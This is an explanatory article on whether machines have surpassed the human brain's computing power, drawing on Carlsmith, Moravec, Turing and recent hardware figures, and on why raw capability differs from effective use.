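# AI and Human Computing Power: Whether Machines Surpass It, and Why Capability Differs from Effective Use

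## What computing power is, and why it is not the same as ability

Computing power is the number of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a system can perform per second. People have compared machines with the human brain on this measure since the first electronic computers of the 1940s. The comparison raises the questions of whether machines have matched and surpassed the brain's computing power, and why a machine with ample computing power, or even a trained skill, may still get little done. Answering the first question does not answer the second, because what a machine accomplishes also depends on its software, how people ask for the work, whether it can recover from mistakes during long tasks, and what its owners let it access.

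Writers on the subject often speak of "parity" with humans, but the word means little unless they specify whether they mean parity in hardware, on a test, on a task or in a job. A machine can be at parity in one of these and far from it in another.

### Two senses of calculating power

In its plain sense, calculating power means arithmetic. Until the middle of the 20th century, a "computer" was usually a person paid to do sums. *Description of the ENIAC and Comments on Electronic Digital Computing Machines* (Eckert, Mauchly and colleagues, 1945) mentions that the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory had a staff of about 200 of them during the Second World War. Much of their work went into the tables gunners used to aim. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) collected the speeds of 253 computing devices and compared them with a person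 who needs 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. On that scale, the best machines before the war were only 10 to 100 times faster than a person with a pencil. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion won four out of five events in a Tokyo contest against the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan.

ENIAC, the electronic computer that the University of Pennsylvania built for the Army and finished in late 1945, ended that sort of contest. Eckert and colleagues reported that it could perform 5,000 additions a second, or about 360 multiplications of ten-digit numbers. It added some 35,000 times faster than Nordhaus's person, who was working with shorter numbers. The margin was smaller on a complete task. In *The ENIAC Story*, Weik (1961) compared times for computing the path of a shell that flies for 60 seconds. A skilled person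 needed about 20 hours even with a desk calculator, while ENIAC needed 30 seconds, which made it 2,400 times faster. By 2006 the fastest computers in Nordhaus's series ran about 2 trillion times faster than hand calculation. Nobody disputes that machines passed people in plain arithmetic eighty years ago.

The other sense covers everything the brain processes, including sight, balance, speech, memory and planning a meal. No instrument measures this in operations per second, so researchers estimate how many machine operations would be enough to do what a brain does. Their estimates vary widely. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible and warned that the science is far from settled.

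The two senses give very different figures for the same brain. Someone who adds two numbers in 7 seconds performs about one seventh of an addition per second. The bottom of Carlsmith's range is some seventy trillion times higher. If the estimates are anywhere near right, people can use almost none of their brain's computing power to add up a bill.

### Operations, training and memory

The usual unit for these comparisons is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on a pair of floating-point numbers. A floating-point number is a string of digits multiplied by some base raised to a power, as in scientific notation, so that the same circuit handles very large and very small quantities. FLOP counts an amount of work, and FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, gives the rate at which a machine does it. The two relate as litres do to litres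 per second. (Engineers often write the rate as "FLOPS", which invites confusion.)

The difference between amount and rate matters because modern AI models need hardware for two separate tasks, running and training. A model consists of a large set of numbers called weights. To run it, a computer takes an input, such as a photograph, and does a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights to produce an output. To train it, a computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve the outputs. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

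Carlsmith gives figures for ResNet-152, a program that recognises what is in a picture. It uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image, but its training took about 10¹⁹, a billion times more. A chip that cost around $10,000 in 2020 can perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At full speed, it would classify the image in a ten-thousandth of a second but take more than a day to do the training. So a claim that a machine has "enough" computing power to equal a brain is incomplete, because the amount needed to run a brain-like system may be far less than the amount needed to produce one.

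Assuming that a computer runs "at full speed" is also generous. An arithmetic circuit cannot calculate until its numbers arrive, so the amount of memory and the speed of moving data limit a computer as surely as its FLOP/s do. Carlsmith explicitly sets these limits aside to study operations alone, and notes that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in AI or brain modelling. One of his examples is a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strength of every connection, so his program had to recompute the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

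ENIAC's small internal memory kept it from making full use of its arithmetic speed. Eckert and colleagues worked through a problem about the air pressure on a pointed shell, which required 90 multiplications at each of about 1,000 points. The computing would take about 5 minutes, but ENIAC would also have to store intermediate results on some 2,000 punched cards, which would take 20 minutes at 100 cards a minute. They expected its successor, EDVAC, to finish the problem in about two minutes, compared with nearly half an hour for ENIAC. EDVAC was to multiply only about three times faster, so most of the gain would come from its larger fast memory.

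Today's language models run into this limit too. The Google engineers Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that such a model handles a user's text in two phases. It first processes all the input at once, and the speed of this phase usually depends on arithmetic. It then produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory again, which leaves the arithmetic units idle for much of this phase. Chip design has made the mismatch worse. Between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold, while the rate at which memory could supply data rose only 17-fold. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, therefore treats reducing data movement as the main way to make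 AI faster. The FLOP/s figure on a specification sheet is best read as a maximum, and a given job may run far below it.

### From computing power to effects in the world

Even if a machine ran at its maximum computing speed, several other things would have to go right before anyone noticed a difference in the world.

1. Computing power: the operations per second that the hardware delivers, with enough memory to keep it busy.
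2. Trained capability: what a system can do under the most favourable conditions anyone has found.
3. Performance on request: what it does when somebody simply asks.
4. Completed long tasks: work of many steps, in which an early error can spoil everything after it.
5. Finished jobs: work that an employer or customer accepts and uses, including the parts that nobody thought to write down.
6. Effects in the world: changes in what an economy produces, in how people live, or in who controls what.

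A chess engine, a program that chooses moves, shows that computing power and ability do not guarantee a good result. An ordinary laptop has the computing power to run one, and the best engines are stronger than any human player. But an engine cannot play an opponent unless something relays the moves, such as a screen, a robot arm or a friend who moves the pieces. The result also depends on the request. If the user enters a knight on the wrong square, or allows a hundredth of a second per move when a minute was available, the engine may return a poor move even though it is as strong as before. A full game requires dozens of sound moves in a row, and a software crash at move 38 can lose it on time.

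Suppose next that a school wants a chess teacher. Besides finding good moves, the teacher must pick opponents of the right level and notice when a child has stopped listening. A chess engine also cannot take the world champion's title, however well it plays, because the organisers of human tournaments do not admit engines. This rule limits the engine's power over events, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on access, resources and permission as well as on skill.

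A system's effective capability is what it does dependably in actual use, which can fall far short of what it can do at its best. A system can be weak at an early link and still do well at a later one, because better software can make up for weaker hardware. Carlsmith points to a framework from the research group AI Impacts that plots which combinations of hardware and software yield the same performance. Likewise, a weak system with a good operator may be more useful than a strong one that nobody uses.

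ENIAC could compute a shell's path in half the time the shell took to fly, but Weik recalls that a new kind of problem took weeks to set up and check because operators had to rearrange plugs and cables by hand. Tubes and power supplies also failed often, and error-free runs were short. One of the larger improvements came in 1948, when engineers followed a suggestion from the mathematician John von Neumann and let operators select instructions with switches while the cables stayed in place. This saved considerable time whenever the problem changed, without making the arithmetic faster. ENIAC's designers, Eckert and colleagues, had written in 1945 that they wanted a high overall speed, counting the time needed to set up the problem and put the results into a useful form.

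### Turing and the Dartmouth proposal

The idea that machines could have adequate hardware and still be held back by something else is about as old as electronic computing. The British mathematician Alan Turing gave its best-known early statement in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing remarked that a man who tried to pass for the machine would fail, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. For the machine to pass as a man, he wrote, it would need adequate storage, sufficient speed and a suitable programme.

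Turing thought enough storage and speed were within reach. He cited estimates of the brain's storage from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, leaned towards the low end, and said he would be surprised if the imitation game required more than 10⁹. That was about 6,000 times what the Manchester computer then held, but he considered 10⁷ practicable with existing techniques and expected engineers to manage the rest. He thought more speed was probably unnecessary, because the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. The remaining problem, he wrote, was "mainly one of programming". He estimated that he produced about a thousand digits of programme a day, and that at this rate sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded none of their work.

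The details behind Turing's confidence about hardware have not held up. He compared the speed of one electronic part with that of one nerve cell, but a brain has billions of nerve cells working at once, while the machines of 1950 performed most of their steps in sequence. His storage figure of 10⁹ binary digits was also too low, at least for the kind of program that eventually could hold a conversation. A single stack of the newest memory that Ma and Patterson describe holds about 550 times as much, and one large language model needs several chips, each with several stacks.

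Turing was more far-sighted about programming. He thought that having sixty people write the programme over fifty years would be too slow, so he proposed writing a simple programme comparable to a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He had tried this on a small scale, by his own account without much success. He also foresaw that the teacher of such a machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. An engineer can look up the speed of a chip, but people have to test a trained system to find out what it can do, and they may test it badly.

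Five years later, four American researchers sought funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, the event that gave artificial intelligence its name. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), by McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, conceded that computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. It argued, however, that the major obstacle was "not lack of machine capacity" but the researchers' own inability to write programs that took full advantage of the machines they had. Turing had still wanted much more storage, but the proposal went further and claimed that existing hardware could already do more than anyone was getting out of it.

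Neither statement was based on a measurement, and the two differed greatly on how much labour was needed. Turing's estimate comes to 3,000 years of one person's work. McCarthy and colleagues hoped that ten people could make a significant advance on at least one of their problems in two months, though this was a more modest goal than a finished thinking machine. Later writers, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, came to believe that computing power determined the pace of progress.

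The two views conflict less than they seem to, because training, as Carlsmith observes, turns computation and data into software that people would not otherwise know how to make. A shortage of good programs can therefore be partly a shortage of computing power. Whether the machines of the 1950s could have run such a program if someone had supplied it is a separate question. The answer depends on how many operations per second would match a brain, and neither Turing nor the Dartmouth group gave a figure for that.

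## How much computation the human brain performs

Published estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. Some of that spread comes from ignorance about the brain, but much of it comes from different definitions of matching a brain. A program that only has to behave like a brain may need far less computing power than one that reproduces the brain's chemistry.

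A human brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a fibre to the neuron's synapses, its junctions with other neurons, where it can trigger the release of chemicals that raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage. When the voltage passes a threshold, the receiving cell fires its own spike. Most inputs arrive on the dendrites, which branch out from the cell body.

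### Counting the signals between neurons

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method. Processes inside a neuron can affect behaviour only by changing the signals it sends to other cells. A program that reproduced those signals correctly could therefore ignore most of the cell's chemistry, and the computation it needed would depend on the number of signals and how much arithmetic each one takes.

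Most estimates put the number of synapses in the brain between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, or 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. The average firing rate is less certain. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates applied roughly that rate to the whole brain. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second, mainly because spikes use energy. He cites Peter Lennie (2003), who calculated an average of 0.16 a second in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Lennie also found that a rate of 1.8 a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Electrode recordings tend to show higher rates, but they also tend to pick up the most active cells.

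The estimate then takes two multiplications:

- 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arriving spikes per second
- 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arriving spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

One FLOP per spike is enough if an arriving spike only changes the next cell's voltage by a fixed amount, the strength of that synapse, because a program can model this with a single addition. The numbers need not be very precise, either. One study that Carlsmith cites found at least 4.7 bits of information in the strength of a synapse, while a standard floating-point number has 32 bits. The estimate of 100 FLOP per spike allows for complications. A spike's effect on the receiving cell rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates that computing that curve takes 40 FLOP and learning takes at least 10 more.

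A program must also work out when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the program may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. At firing rates below one per second, these frequent updates offset the smaller number of neurons. The amount of computation depends on how much detail the model of a neuron includes.

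| Model of one neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, as in artificial neural networks | 1 | 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's model, with two equations | 13 | 1 ms | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the flow of ions through the cell's membrane | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley equations are more detailed than necessary, and his impression is that many computational neuroscientists would agree. He therefore estimates that firing also requires between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. For learning, meaning the changes that experience makes to synapses and cells, he allows another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. Simple learning rules need perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP for each update of a synapse, and slower changes, such as the growth of new connections, happen too rarely to add much computation. The brain also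 signals in other ways, including through hormone-like molecules that drift between cells. Carlsmith expects these to add little to the total because they are generally slower and less precise, and some are rare. A neuron that makes oxytocin, for example, releases about one packet of it every few seconds. Even if signalling, firing and learning were all at the top of their ranges, the sum would be 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and a factor of three hardly matters in an estimate this coarse.

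The range could still be too low or too high. Its upper end depends on the program computing nothing at a synapse until a spike arrives. Many brain simulations don't work that way, and a program that had to update every synapse each millisecond would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, each requiring at least one FLOP. On the other hand, neurons are noisy and many do overlapping work, so a program might not have to represent them individually.

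Experiments cannot yet settle how much computation the brain performs, because nobody has a complete working model of even a very small nervous system. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. No simulation behaves like the worm across many situations, though the main obstacle does not seem to be a shortage of FLOP/s. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter everything. They found interesting patterns but could not work out how the chip processed information.

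Experts therefore disagree largely because they place the burden of proof differently. Some start from a simple model that has had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and want evidence before they leave anything out. Carlsmith is closer to the first group, and readers closer to the second will find his range too low.

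### Scaling up from the eye

Another approach is to measure how much computing power an existing program needs to do the work of one part of the brain, then scale that figure up to the size of the whole brain. This doesn't require modelling neurons. *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998) uses this approach with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

The retina sends its output down about a million nerve fibres. Moravec took each fibre to report an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and estimated that the retina processes about ten images per second. Robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina would therefore take 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second, which is 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec judged the brain to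 be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. An instruction is not quite a FLOP, since it may only move or compare data, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Moravec's estimate depends heavily on his choice to scale from the retina to the brain by volume. By his figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by number of neurons would give a factor of only 1,000 and a total of 10¹² instructions per second. His method also implies about 10 instructions per second for each neuron in the retina but 1,000 for each neuron in the brain. He conceded that even 1,000 was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His estimate was for efficient programs that imitate the combined behavior of groups of about a thousand neurons.

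The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain. Researchers are drawn to it because it is unusually simple to study, with light as its input, spikes as its output, and signals that flow almost entirely in one direction. It has to be thin and transparent because light passes through it. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter companion to his main study, Carlsmith adds that the retina is more specialised than the rest of the brain and changes less with experience. Nobody knows whether replacing a cubic millimetre of tissue used to plan sentences would take more computing power than replacing the same volume of tissue used to detect edges.

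The retina does more than detect edges. It can also anticipate the path of a moving object, signal when something expected fails to appear, and adjust to different light levels. Newer artificial neural networks predict the spikes of retinal cells better than simple edge detectors can, and Carlsmith roughly estimates that modeling a whole retina with them would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Scaling this up by factors of 1,000 to a million gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain, while the same factors applied to Moravec's figure give 10¹² to 10¹⁵. For the same tissue, the newer programs thus need at least 10,000 times as much computing power as the simple one. Either the simple program misses most of what the retina does, or the newer ones use more computation than necessary, and probably both are true to some extent.

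Carlsmith also considers the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. Around 2019, a program that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories could use about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise around ten images a second, so matching that pace takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up by neuron count gives 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. This is surely too low, because the visual cortex also contributes to movement, prediction and learning, and because the programs of that period made mistakes that no person would make. Eric Drexler made a similar comparison in 2019 with programs for vision, speech recognition and translation, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity.

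### The limit set by the brain's energy supply

Physics offers a ceiling that does not depend on knowing how neurons work. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum energy to erase one bit is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7×10²¹ bits per second. Anders Sandberg, whom Carlsmith quotes, published a limit of 1.6×10²² bits per second in 2016. He used a minimum energy of 1.3×10⁻²¹ joules, which is smaller than the formula gives at body temperature.

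Converting this limit on erasures into a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming that a computer needs no more than one FLOP to replace each bit the brain erases. The assumption is generous in one respect, because a single FLOP on an ordinary chip consists of many simpler logical steps, most of which discard information. But it could fail if the brain computes without erasing bits, which Landauer's principle permits in theory, because the brain could then do more computation than its energy use suggests. A digital computer might also need a great deal of arithmetic to imitate a process that takes little energy in living tissue, such as ions drifting through a membrane.

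Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, but he thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit. The brain probably operates far below that limit. He cites a 1998 estimate by Simon Laughlin and colleagues that nerve cells and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. If the same were true of the whole brain, it would erase only about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits per second. This is close to the range from counting spikes, but the two are only loosely comparable because one is in bits and the other is in FLOP.

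### Counting messages in place of operations

A large computer may spend much of its time moving data. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, argued that the same could be true of the brain and that it made sense to compare the two on internal communication. Supercomputer engineers already had a suitable test, in which a machine builds a large network of points and connections and then searches it. The machine's score is the number of connections it follows per second, expressed as traversed edges per second (TEPS).

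Nobody can run this test on a brain, but Grace reasoned that the brain is already a network and that a spike crossing a synapse counts as traversing one edge. With 1.8 to 3.2×10¹⁴ synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the brain would perform 0.18 to 6.4×10¹⁴ traversed edges per second (TEPS).

AI Impacts, the group Grace wrote for, then converted this TEPS estimate into FLOP/s. Among eight supercomputers, the typical machine performed 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform about 10¹⁶ to 3.4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is around or above the top of Carlsmith's range.

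The FLOPS estimate converted from TEPS should not count as independent support for the mechanistic estimate, because both start from the number of synapses multiplied by the firing rate. They differ mainly in how much computation they assign to each spike. The supercomputers' ratio works out at more than 500 FLOP per traversed edge, compared with Carlsmith's 1 to 100, because engineers can add arithmetic circuits more easily than they can move data between distant parts of a machine. Brains might well have the opposite balance, with much wiring and little arithmetic, and AI Impacts had not investigated whether the ratio applies to them. The TEPS figure is more credible as a measure of communication alone, which requires no such conversion.

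### Copying the brain in detail

The highest estimates come from people who want to copy a particular brain. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain at different levels of detail in their 2008 study of whole brain emulation. Participants in a workshop on the subject thought three of those levels were the most plausible.

- A spiking neural network, which represents neurons, synapses and the spikes between them, needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.
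- An electrophysiological model, which follows voltages and ion channels within different parts of each cell, needs 10²² FLOP/s.
- A model of the metabolome, the cell's stock of small molecules, needs 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

Sandberg and Bostrom's rough estimates of the computation needed to simulate a brain range from 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that tracks the random behaviour of single molecules. Carlsmith points out that their figure of 10¹⁸ for a spiking network seems inconsistent with their method, since 10¹⁵ components, each taking 10 FLOP a thousand times a second, would require 10¹⁹.

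A spiking network represents much the same things as Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate but requires at least ten times more FLOP/s than the top of his range. Most of the gap arises because the network updates every component each millisecond, while Carlsmith counts computation only for spikes that arrive. Simulations beyond that level use the extra FLOP/s to model biological detail, and nobody has shown that a brain would perform its tasks any worse without it. Someone who wants to preserve a particular person's memories may have good reason to include the detail anyway, because it is hard to tell in advance which parts hold the memories. The resulting figures are cautious estimates for copying a brain and are little guide to how much computing power a machine would need to do the same jobs in some other way.

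### How much is probably enough

After weighing these methods and speaking with more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is necessary at under 10%. These are personal judgments of probability, and they still allow a sizeable chance, perhaps more than a third, that the requirement falls in the million-fold gap between the two figures.

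On balance, Carlsmith found the arguments for going below his main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ stronger than those for going above it. He was cautious about this judgement, partly because the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures. He added that it is easier to show that an amount of computation is enough than that it is strictly necessary.

The conclusion also holds only if the machine has the right software, whether trained or written by hand, and this may be very hard to create. The figure covers only running that software, not any training used to produce it.

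### Whether a single neuron is a computer in itself

All the lower estimates treat a neuron as a device that adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. Some neuroscientists think this is far too simple. Dendrites can generate spikes themselves, and inputs that arrive close together on one branch can have a much larger effect than the same inputs spread across many branches. If every neuron computes a great deal before it fires, counting spikes at synapses will miss most of the brain's computation.

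David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London made the best-known attempt to measure this work, first in a 2020 preprint that Carlsmith examined and then in a 2021 paper. They began with a detailed computer model of a single rodent neuron, a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex. They fed it random inputs and trained an artificial neural network to predict its voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond. The network needed seven layers of 128 units each to imitate the cell accurately. When they removed the electrical currents through NMDA receptors from the model cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. NMDA receptors respond more strongly as the local voltage rises, so their effects do not simply add up.

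Carlsmith estimates that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, to model one millisecond of a neuron's activity, or about 2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s. His own estimate of what the brain needs allows at most a million FLOP/s per neuron. At the network's rate, a brain with 10¹¹ neurons would need 2×10²¹ FLOP/s, which is above the level he gave less than a 10% chance of being necessary.

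That total is probably too high by a factor of five or more, because it multiplies the computation estimated for a cortical pyramidal cell by 100 billion, and only about 10 to 20 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cortex. Beniaguev and colleagues also described their network as an upper bound and thought a smaller one might do. They required millisecond precision, which the brain may not need, since it tolerates a good deal of noise in spike timing.

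The energy limit is another reason to doubt the total of 2×10²¹ FLOP/s, which is within a factor of four of the Landauer ceiling. If the brain had to erase one bit for each of those operations, it would be running close to the best efficiency that physics allows, but Laughlin estimates that nerve cells use at least 100,000 times the minimum energy. It seems more likely that the network needs most of its arithmetic because it is poorly suited to imitating a neuron.

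Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith on the study, suggested a way to set an upper limit on the computation that dendrites add. Because dendrites form a tree, the number of places where inputs can combine in a complicated way cannot exceed the number of inputs. If a threshold-like step takes 10 FLOP, adding up a neuron's 1,000 inputs and applying one such step takes 1,010 FLOP. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own step, raises the total to 1,120. Even with as many steps as inputs, the total would grow only about elevenfold. Several experts found this persuasive and one did not. However, the limit applies only to a program that already processes every input at every moment. A program that computes only when spikes arrive could need a hundred times as much computation, or more, if it had to update every branch each millisecond.

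Some experts also argued that a neuron must be doing something simple because it receives and sends so little information, but Carlsmith was not convinced. Finding the two prime factors of one number of about 800 bits took about 900 years of processor time, although the number and its factors fit in a few lines of text. Neurons presumably do not factor large numbers, but the example shows that a small input and output can require a large computation.

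In July 2026, Segev's group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem extended the work to human cells. Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) reported that human neurons can perform more complex computations than those of other mammals. The underlying paper, *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, used only human and rat cells, so its comparison was narrower than the news report suggests.

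An earlier version of the study gives the method in detail. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, built computer models of 12 human and 12 rat neurons, three from each of four levels of the cortex. They kept the imitating network at a fixed size, three layers of 128 units, and measured how well it predicted each neuron's spikes. Their measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a moment with a spike than to a moment without one. They converted it into a "functional complexity index":

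index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

The index is 0 when the AUC is 0.999 and 1 when the AUC is 0.9, so a higher value means the neuron is harder to imitate. The human neurons averaged 0.3803 and the rat neurons 0.2244. Part of the difference came from shape, as the total area of a neuron's dendrites alone accounted for 74% of the variation in the index. Synapses also contributed. When the team gave all 24 cells rat synapses, the gap between the species shrank but did not disappear. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review from the same group, compared one human cell with one rat cell and found the human cell harder to imitate with every network the group tried. The finding also fits older work. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (2018) proposed a different index, based on how many branches of a neuron can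 produce strong NMDA responses at the same time without interfering with each other. Aizenbud and colleagues note that human cells from the cortex's upper layers have more of these independent units than rodent cells.

Human neurons do appear to be more complex than rat neurons, at least in these models, but the implications for the brain's FLOP/s are much less clear. Working backwards through the formula gives an average AUC of about 0.997 for rat cells and 0.994 for human cells. The shortfall from a perfect score was roughly twice as large for human cells, but small for both. The imitating network was also the same size for every cell, so the index does not measure how large a network each cell would require. According to the team's data release on the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face, *FCI neuron TCNs*, each trained network takes up 59 megabytes, which corresponds to about 15 million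 weights. If the network uses each weight once per millisecond, it needs some 3×10¹⁰ FLOP/s, about as much as the seven-layer network of 2021.

The new work therefore does not raise the highest estimate by much, and it has the same problems. The team trained its networks on computer models of neurons driven by random inputs, and it is uncertain how closely those models match living cells. In SciTechDaily's *A Single Human Neuron Is Far More Powerful Than Scientists Thought*, Segev calls a single human neuron "an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device". That may be true, but how hard something is to predict does not measure how much useful work it does. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which no one can use as a supercomputer even though forecasting it takes one.

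Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a far more informative experiment, in which a living pyramidal neuron would be trained on a task their network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, Carlsmith's budget per neuron would look much too small. Paul Christiano, another of Carlsmith's advisers, was very sceptical that one neuron could do it.

### Why "enough to match" is not "what the brain does"

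The hurricane example illustrates a problem with asking how much computation the brain performs. Carlsmith compares his task to that of someone who wants to build a brick bridge and can study only one existing bridge. If that bridge is made of brick, counting its bricks shows how many are enough, although a better design might use fewer. If it is made of steel, the builder can still work out how many bricks would carry the same load, but asking how many bricks the bridge "really" contains makes no sense. The brain is like the steel bridge, in that one can estimate how many FLOP would be enough to match its abilities, but not how many it "really" performs.

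Simulating a neuron can take far more computation than doing its job directly. One neuron in the locust, for example, helps the insect jump away from objects on a collision course. Researchers think the electrical processes in its dendrites and cell body effectively take logarithms, add and multiply. Simulating those processes faithfully would take a great many operations, but a program that only had to trigger the jump at the right moment could do the calculation directly with a handful.

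Evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch, and it had to work with slow, noisy parts that must grow, repair themselves and run on little energy. A machine without those constraints might do the same jobs with far fewer operations than any model of neurons requires. Christiano suspects that these savings have limits, because he expects that at least some human tasks use most of the brain's resources and that the brain performs them about as efficiently as possible. For those tasks, an estimate based on the brain would be close to the minimum computation needed.

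No single figure for the brain's computation is definitive, so anyone comparing it with a machine has to state which estimate they are using. A machine's brain-equivalent is its FLOP/s divided by that estimate. A computer that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is equivalent to one brain on Carlsmith's middle figure, a hundred brains at the bottom of his range and a hundredth of a brain at the top. On Sandberg and Bostrom's metabolome model, it is equivalent to one ten-billionth of a brain.

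## Whether machines have passed the brain's estimated computing power

Machines had already passed the middle estimate for one human brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, when Carlsmith published it in 2020. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer then performed about 4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, four times the top of his main range. A single AI chip now exceeds 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Whether machines have also passed the higher estimates, or the combined computing power of all human brains, depends on the machine and the estimate.

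### The speeds of current machines

A figure in FLOP/s means little without its numerical precision, the number of bits a machine uses to store each number. A 64-bit number is accurate to about 16 decimal digits, while a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. AI models work well with coarse numbers, and designers use them because they make chips faster. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed. Epoch AI is a research group that estimates how much AI hardware exists and where it is.

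Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, is a typical current AI chip. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists its speed as 9×10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers, which works out to about 2.2×10¹⁵ with 16-bit numbers. As of October 2026, Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, had only recently begun to ship, according to Epoch AI.

The fastest scientific supercomputer is LineShine in Shenzhen, China. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (June 2026) reports a measured speed of 2.198×10¹⁸ FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, on a test that involves solving a huge set of equations. On a test that allows lower-precision numbers, LineShine reaches only 7.9×10¹⁸ FLOP/s because it has no special hardware for them. The American machine El Capitan, second in TOP500's main ranking, reaches 1.67×10¹⁹ FLOP/s on that test.

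LineShine was still first in November, but Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reported that only 27 of the 500 ranked machines were new, the fewest since the list began in 1993. Most new hardware goes to AI data centres instead. The largest by computing capacity is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

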